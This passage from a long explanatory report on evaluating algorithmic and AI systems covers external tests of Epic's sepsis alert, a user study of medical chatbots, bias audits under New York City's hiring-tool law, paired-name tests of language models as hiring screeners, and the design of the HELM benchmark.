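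One widely discussed external validation tested an alert for sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

### The Michigan test

Epic Systems makes record-keeping software for more than half of US hospitals and health systems. Its Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted, uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact in the record a fixed weight and converts the weighted sum into a risk. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers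 Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, which had not supplied any of Epic's data. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also counted it if it had a suitable diagnosis code plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Michigan's alert went off at a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The published totals imply these counts:

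| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate, was 33%. Picking 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

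A correct alert also helps only if the staff have not already acted. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That is one patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified its cases from billing codes. Hospitals, and even departments within them, use these codes differently, so a model trained on them partly learns local billing habits. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. Singh considered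 Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

The timing matters because the patient's record includes what the doctors do. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise after the doctor already suspected the sepsis that the alert was meant to flag. Researchers call this label leakage. Jenna Wiens, who worked on a later Michigan study, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that she suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicions.

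That later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), covered 77,582 hospital stays. The researchers took the highest score from each stay, because an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. They then varied when they stopped counting scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
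|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, lactate tests or blood cultures. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, an alert in the last row gave staff almost no information.

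An AUC of 0.47 could result from differences in how long patients were scored, even if the model didn't rank them backwards. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within five hours of admission, so the model had little time to give them a high score. A patient with neither sepsis nor any of those orders could be scored until discharge, often days later. Even random scores would tend to reach a higher maximum over the longer period, which would push the AUC below 0.5.

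Epic objected to the threshold used in the 2021 study, saying in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher one would suit physicians and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would catch even fewer cases, less than a third of them. The AUC would stay at 0.63 because it is calculated across all thresholds. Responding to complaints about secrecy, Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers can see the model's formula and inputs.

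After the 2024 study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's benefits for patients. Even an inaccurate model could benefit patients if its alerts make staff look at them sooner. At one hospital, mortality among patients who scored 5 or more and had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after it introduced the model. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of other changes in care.

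### The second version

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Some of this spread comes from differences between the hospitals' patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick.

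Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that hospitals train this version on their own patients and that it predicts sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

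| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The old version's AUC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one was better at every site. The new version also lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it depends much less on what clinicians already suspect. But the thresholds differ so much between sites that if Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, its alert would catch fewer than 60% of cases.

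The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. If those patients count as misses, the share of cases caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

Staff would also see more false alarms than the table suggests, because the table counts only one alert per stay, while the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged each score separately, they found that staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours left fewer alerts, but most of those were still false.

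The ground truth is also flawed because the study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. This leaves out untreated cases, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can become more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring, although the hospitals had already been using the old alert.

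Sepsis-3 may also set the start of the illness too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patients met the definition. The median correct alert at Emory came only 1.9 hours before that point, though still 1.4 hours before clinicians there placed their first relevant order. The surveyed clinicians may have chosen to treat earlier because sepsis is easier to spot in a written summary than on a busy ward.

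The 2026 study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Chatbots alone and with their users

A sepsis alert takes its data from the patient's record, whereas a medical chatbot used at home has only what the user types, and the user must decide what to do with the reply. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) describe early medical benchmarks as sets of exam questions that measure recall of facts more than usefulness in practice. They also warn that leakage can affect tests of language models. An evaluator testing whether a model can identify sepsis shouldn't show it notes that mention the antibiotics.

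Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. The University of Oxford called this the largest user study of language models for helping the public make medical decisions, in its announcement *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

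The researchers assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
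|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate somewhat under half. Chatbot users chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

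The study found neither a benefit nor a harm in the choice of a course of action, which probably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. It could have missed a small effect, because with 600 responses per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, and somewhat more if two responses from the same person tend to be similar. Better conversations would not have solved the whole problem, because when tested alone, the models chose the wrong course of action in 35 to 51% of cases.

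Much of the models' knowledge did not reach users in conversation. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

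Users then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly more often than if participants had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

### What testing with people adds and costs

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have revealed these problems. They tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

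The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did. The simulated results for each scenario barely predicted people's choices of action and did not predict the conditions people named at all. The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Either test would have given a developer little warning of how real users would do.

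The study also differed from real use because its participants were not ill or frightened. A person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic. The ten scenarios were mostly about common conditions, so they provide little evidence about rare diseases. The researchers used invented cases to avoid harming anyone, and they recommend more realistic tests only after chatbots succeed on these. McKinney and colleagues describe testing medical models in general first on stored data, then in a silent trial, in which the model runs on current cases without affecting care, and then in a randomised comparison with routine care.

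Each participant received £2.25, for a total of about £2,900. That total excludes the work of seven doctors and the research team, three pilot studies, and payments to 98 people whom the researchers replaced because the chatbots failed to respond. Collecting the data took eight weeks, from August to October 2024. The paper appeared online on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months after the last response.

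All three models date from 2024, so the percentages should not be used to describe the chatbots of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether their users would do better. Some failures happened because people left out symptoms, and a more knowledgeable model won't fix that unless it also asks better questions. An evaluator could test whether users do better by repeating the experiment with a current model and a new control group. At the same rate, paying 600 participants for two scenarios each would cost £1,350. Doctors would also need to write new scenarios in case the model had trained on the published ones.

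## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Nearly all the evaluations described so far were voluntary. But since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

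### What the law requires

The law covers private employers, city agencies and employment agencies that hire or promote people for jobs in the city, including remote jobs that report mainly to an office there. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), DCWP proposed two versions of the detailed rules and held a public hearing on each.

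The law covers a tool that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, ranking or classification, but only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gives the score the same weight as an interview is therefore exempt, even if another company using the same software needs an audit.

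Giving people the final say may not change the outcome much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated language model that preferred some races. It reports that participants followed the model's recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites. The summary gives the results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, along with the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool, but need not offer another way to apply unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

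Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) explain in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the auditor can't be anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or who has an employment relationship with the employer. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and the law places no duties on vendors, so the auditor often can't inspect the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how they access the algorithm and what evidence they collect.

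### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of the applicants in one group and 21% in another, the second group's ratio is

$$\frac{0.21}{0.30} = 0.70$$

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US employment agencies, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The second group would need a selection rate of at least 24% to reach 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on the results. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

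The ratio is also uncertain when there are few applicants. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around a ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.43 to 1.14. Even with 1,000 in each, it runs from 0.60 to 0.82, which includes the four-fifths mark of 0.80.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The disparity could be much larger among the applicants interviewed if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and their averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews the top 5% of all applicants, it interviews 6.3% of the first group and 3.7% of the second, for a ratio of 0.60.

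### What the audits leave out

An impact ratio doesn't include any information about who would do the job well, so an auditor can't use it to calculate error rates like those in the COMPAS dispute. A tool that chose people by lottery would get ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real records. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found an audit that used scores from a random number generator, which provide no evidence about the tool.

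Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) explains that the audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, which federal law protects. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case about software that automatically rejected older applicants. Local Law 144 audits are not designed to detect age discrimination of this kind.

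Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, this removed 20% of the impact ratios, mostly for indigenous groups.

Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, even if they set different thresholds, and this can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. The first selects 30% of A and 18% of B, a ratio of 0.60, while the second selects 30% of both. Their pooled ratio is 0.80, and both can publish it. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

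Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 270 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.90, but another 200 applicants didn't state their group. If all 200 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, the group's selection rate would be 270/1,200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If they all belonged to group B and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.31.

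Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.80. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.80.

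### The search for published audits

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so researchers had to look for them on employers' websites. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates or offer many internships, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

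| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had no openings in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The low counts don't prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might give its output too little weight for the law to apply. It might have posted an audit where the students didn't find it, or might send notices only to people who apply, and the students didn't apply. Other explanations would be breaches, such as deciding not to publish a completed audit. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. When the researchers emailed employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply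 to them.

The audits that employers publish probably show better results than the average audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first study were below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Keeping a bad audit private can make financial sense, because a fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.70 could help applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer more.

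Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's nine out of 386, which is a share of individual ratios. The reports in that study contained about 30 ratios each, and a single low one is enough to put an audit in the 53%. The researchers also found updated 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

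Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. That reduces algorithmic bias, but it could increase discrimination overall if the people who took over the screening are more biased than the software.

### How the city enforced the law

Mayuga (2025), then the head of DCWP, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to enforce the law, and had not received many complaints.

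In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of compliance, especially since applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives a score.

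The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. All 32 had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had not published one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly and examine audits more closely, but declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified.

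WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes more funding, more staff and more aggressive enforcement at DCWP under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. This doesn't guarantee more checks on hiring tools, because DCWP also enforces many other consumer and worker protection laws.

Applicants can also go to court. In December 2025, New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. President Trump, by contrast, had ordered federal agencies that April to give such cases low priority. Applicants can sue vendors too. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a major supplier of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

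### Paired applications

Labour economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them made-up applications. In a paired test, two applications differ only in the name, which suggests a different race or sex, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the name. In a similar 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.67.

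*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a paired test of 14 language models. The researchers wrote four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, making 24,024 pairs. Both applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview. They set the models to give their most probable answer, to keep chance out of the results. A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

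The table shows eight of the models. A positive number means that the model favoured white names or men.

| Model | Release | White minus Black, in percentage points (95% interval) | Men minus women, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 |
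| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 (−1.32 to −0.73) | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 (−0.87 to −0.47) | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and men. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, though two of those nine results could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training to make models behave well reversed the bias. They didn't test this explanation, and their evidence for a reversal includes only one model from before 2024.

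Only the pairs that got different answers affect the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black applicant did, McNemar's test uses

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if names made no difference on average. GPT-3.5-turbo had 953 and 443 such pairs, which gives about 186. GPT-5.4-mini had 871 and 904, which gives 0.58, so there is no sign that it favours either group. But its answer differed between the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of all pairs. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average gap is close to zero even though an individual applicant could still miss an interview because of her name.

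Other studies differ on the direction of the bias. *Linguistic Triggers* cites a 2024 test of software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. White names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't show how large the gaps were. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that some models scored the named ones higher and others scored them lower. The effects of race and sex also depended on the model and the résumé.

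These studies used different models and tasks, so an employer can't assume that a result applies to its own tool. Gao and colleagues used one prompt and mostly smaller, cheaper models. GPT-3.5-turbo also approved 91% of applicants, more than any real recruiter could. Names can suggest social class or age as well as race, so it helps to test many names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex.

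### What each test can miss

A paired test can detect gaps that are too small to stand out in a selection-rate audit. GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98, well above the four-fifths (0.80) mark. Of the gaps in the table, only Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women would produce a ratio below that mark, at about 0.79 for men.

Selection rates can also hide discrimination when the groups differ in qualifications. Suppose 30% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B are qualified. If a tool selects every qualified applicant from A but only three-quarters of the qualified applicants from B, it selects 30% of each group and the impact ratio is 1. A paired test would find the discrimination, because the tool would reject some qualified applicants under a group B name and select them under a group A name.

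Conversely, a tool can pass a paired test and still have a low impact ratio if it ignores names but uses something else that differs between groups. Suppose a tool rejects anyone who has spent a year out of work, and would otherwise select 30% of men and 30% of women. If three in ten of the women it would otherwise select have had such a break, and none of the men have, the tool selects 21% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.70. A paired test would find no difference, because both applicants in each pair have the same work history.

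If women sued over that tool under New York State law, the employer would have to show that rejecting people with career breaks is related to the job, and that no less discriminatory practice would serve the same need. The employer would need evidence about how people with and without career breaks perform at work, which neither test collects.

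## HELM and the measurement of language models on many tasks

A language model that screens résumés can also summarise a news story, answer a chemistry question or sort a bank's customer messages, so testing it on one task doesn't show how well it does the others. By 2022 there were many tests, but each developer chose its own. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) counted 405 datasets in the published results of more than 40 models. Two well-known models, Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, had no dataset in common in their original papers. Several others had no public results.

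Scores on the same dataset were not always comparable, because developers tested their models in different ways. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending for a short passage, some developers first trained their model on examples from the dataset, while others only put a few examples in the prompt. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models therefore built Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) to run many models on the same tasks in the same way.

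### A grid of scenarios and measures

HELM's basic unit is the scenario, a combination of a task, a type of text and a language, such as answering questions about film scripts in English. The researchers chose 16 core scenarios, all in English, and seven measures. They could apply 98 of the 112 possible pairings of scenario and measure.

| Measure | What the researchers computed | Core scenarios covered |
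|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers, or overlap with a reference answer | 16 |
| Calibration | Gap between the model's probabilities and its share of right answers | 14 |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each question | 14 |
| Fairness | The same, with changes to the dialect, or to the race or sex of people mentioned | 14 |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's text mentions different groups | 12 |
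| Toxicity | Share of replies that a separate program flags as toxic | 12 |
| Efficiency | Time per reply, and energy used in training where known | 16 |

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" lists the desirable qualities first and then looks for data, so a reader can see what is missing. For instance, it leaves out interpretability because measuring it requires more than black-box access, and privacy because measuring it requires knowing how the developer built the model. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, such as reasoning and the copying of copyrighted books.

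Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Anyone could download ten of them, 17 were available only through their owners' interfaces, and the owners of the other three gave the project special access. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and afterwards on 96.0%. The work took about 17 million queries, $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

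OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall in HELM. But on one small task, deciding which papers should pass the screening for a review of research on charitable donations, it scored 40.8%, while several other models scored 97.5%. The overall winner would have been a bad choice for a user with that task. The 97.5% is suspicious, however, because when several models get exactly the same high score on a yes-or-no task, they may all be giving the more common answer every time.

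### One prompt for thirty models

HELM gave every model a plain prompt with five solved examples followed by the test question. All questions in a scenario came with the same five examples in a given run, and HELM ran everything three times with different examples to see how much the choice of examples affected the results. It used at most 1,000 test questions per scenario.

The wording and layout of a prompt can greatly change a model's score. Meta's OPT model had an accuracy of 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible ending had its own prompt, which made it one of the most accurate models. When the prompt listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, its accuracy was 30.2%, barely better than guessing. Different models did best with different layouts, so using the same prompt for all of them favours some. HELM also tested T0++ with five examples in the prompt, although its makers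 had designed it to work with none. Liang and colleagues suggest that developers state how their models should be tested.

Developers who choose their own prompts can choose ones that raise their models' scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used a common prompt to test models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, compared with the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 60.1% to 56.6%. But most of the differences were under two points, and several models scored slightly higher than their developers had claimed, so developers can't generally have chosen prompts that inflated their scores.

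### Measures borrowed from classifiers

When a language model sorts comments or answers multiple-choice questions, it is doing a classifier's job, and the older measures carry over with little change. Calibration needs some extra machinery. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the evaluator groups answers to which the model gave similar probabilities into bins, and compares each bin's average probability with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across the bins:

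$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|acc_b - conf_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $n$ is the total number of answers, $acc_b$ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and $conf_b$ is the average probability the model gave to all the bin's answers. HELM uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

Take 20 answers in two bins. The ten least confident answers have an average probability of 0.55, and seven of them are right. The ten most confident have an average of 0.95, and eight are right. The gaps are 0.15 in both bins, so

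$$ECE = \tfrac{10}{20}\times|0.70-0.55| + \tfrac{10}{20}\times|0.80-0.95| = 0.15$$

The model's average probability is 0.75 and it got 75% of the answers right, so comparing the two overall averages would not have revealed the problem. The bins show that the model is too cautious on one half of the questions and too confident on the other.

ECE is never quite zero in practice, because chance also produces gaps between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. With 1,000 answers in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities were all near 0.7 would still have an ECE of about 0.04. HELM also reports accuracy on the tenth of the questions where the model's probability is highest. Like the AUC, this accuracy depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is more useful than ECE for an organisation that plans to pass doubtful cases to a person.

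Liang and colleagues found no general relationship between accuracy and calibration. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on a set of elementary science questions.

HELM tests robustness by making small changes that shouldn't alter the answer, such as misspellings and different capitalisation, much as CheckList's invariance tests do. ImageNet-C averages results over its kinds of damage, but HELM takes the worst result for each question. On questions about stories, the score of a model from Microsoft and Nvidia fell from 72.6% to 38.9%. Inconsistency can cause part of such a fall. If a question had five versions and a model got each one right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all five right only 59% of the time, even if the misspellings made no difference.

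The fairness measure works in the same way, with questions reworded into African American English or with names and pronouns swapped. Only a few scenarios had labels that allowed a direct comparison between groups. On one of these, which asks whether online comments are toxic, OPT was right about 51.3% of the comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned white people. With the misspellings and similar changes, its accuracy fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. The first pair of figures alone would have shown almost no disparity, though both are close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

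### Free text and missing probabilities

Fourteen of the grid's cells are empty. Eight are bias and toxicity scores for four multiple-choice scenarios, in which the model writes nothing that could be biased or toxic. The other six are calibration, robustness and fairness scores for two summarisation scenarios. Calibration is missing because a summary has no single probability of being right, and robustness and fairness are missing because it is hard to specify how the correct summary should change when the article is changed.

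Calibration also requires the model's probabilities. Five of the 30 models in 2022 did not supply usable ones, and a bug made those from AI21 Labs incorrect. Many companies now withhold them. Newer ways of prompting also make the probabilities less informative. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), a successor to the original test, only two scenarios are multiple-choice, and for those the prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Once a model has written reasoning that concludes the answer is C, it will give C a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. An evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage and compute the ECE from that, but the result measures how well the model's stated confidence, rather than its probabilities, matches its accuracy.

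The bias and toxicity measures apply only to text that the model writes. The researchers measured bias by counting words. If a model's replies contain five male terms and two female ones, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, and their average distance from one half is 0.21. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, an existing program for rating online comments, because other researchers had studied its faults thoroughly. In an example from the paper, it flags the phrase "son of an immigrant grocer" as toxic. Liang and colleagues concede that they did not specify what they meant by toxicity, so the score measures whatever the program rates as toxic.

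### What HELM had become by 2026

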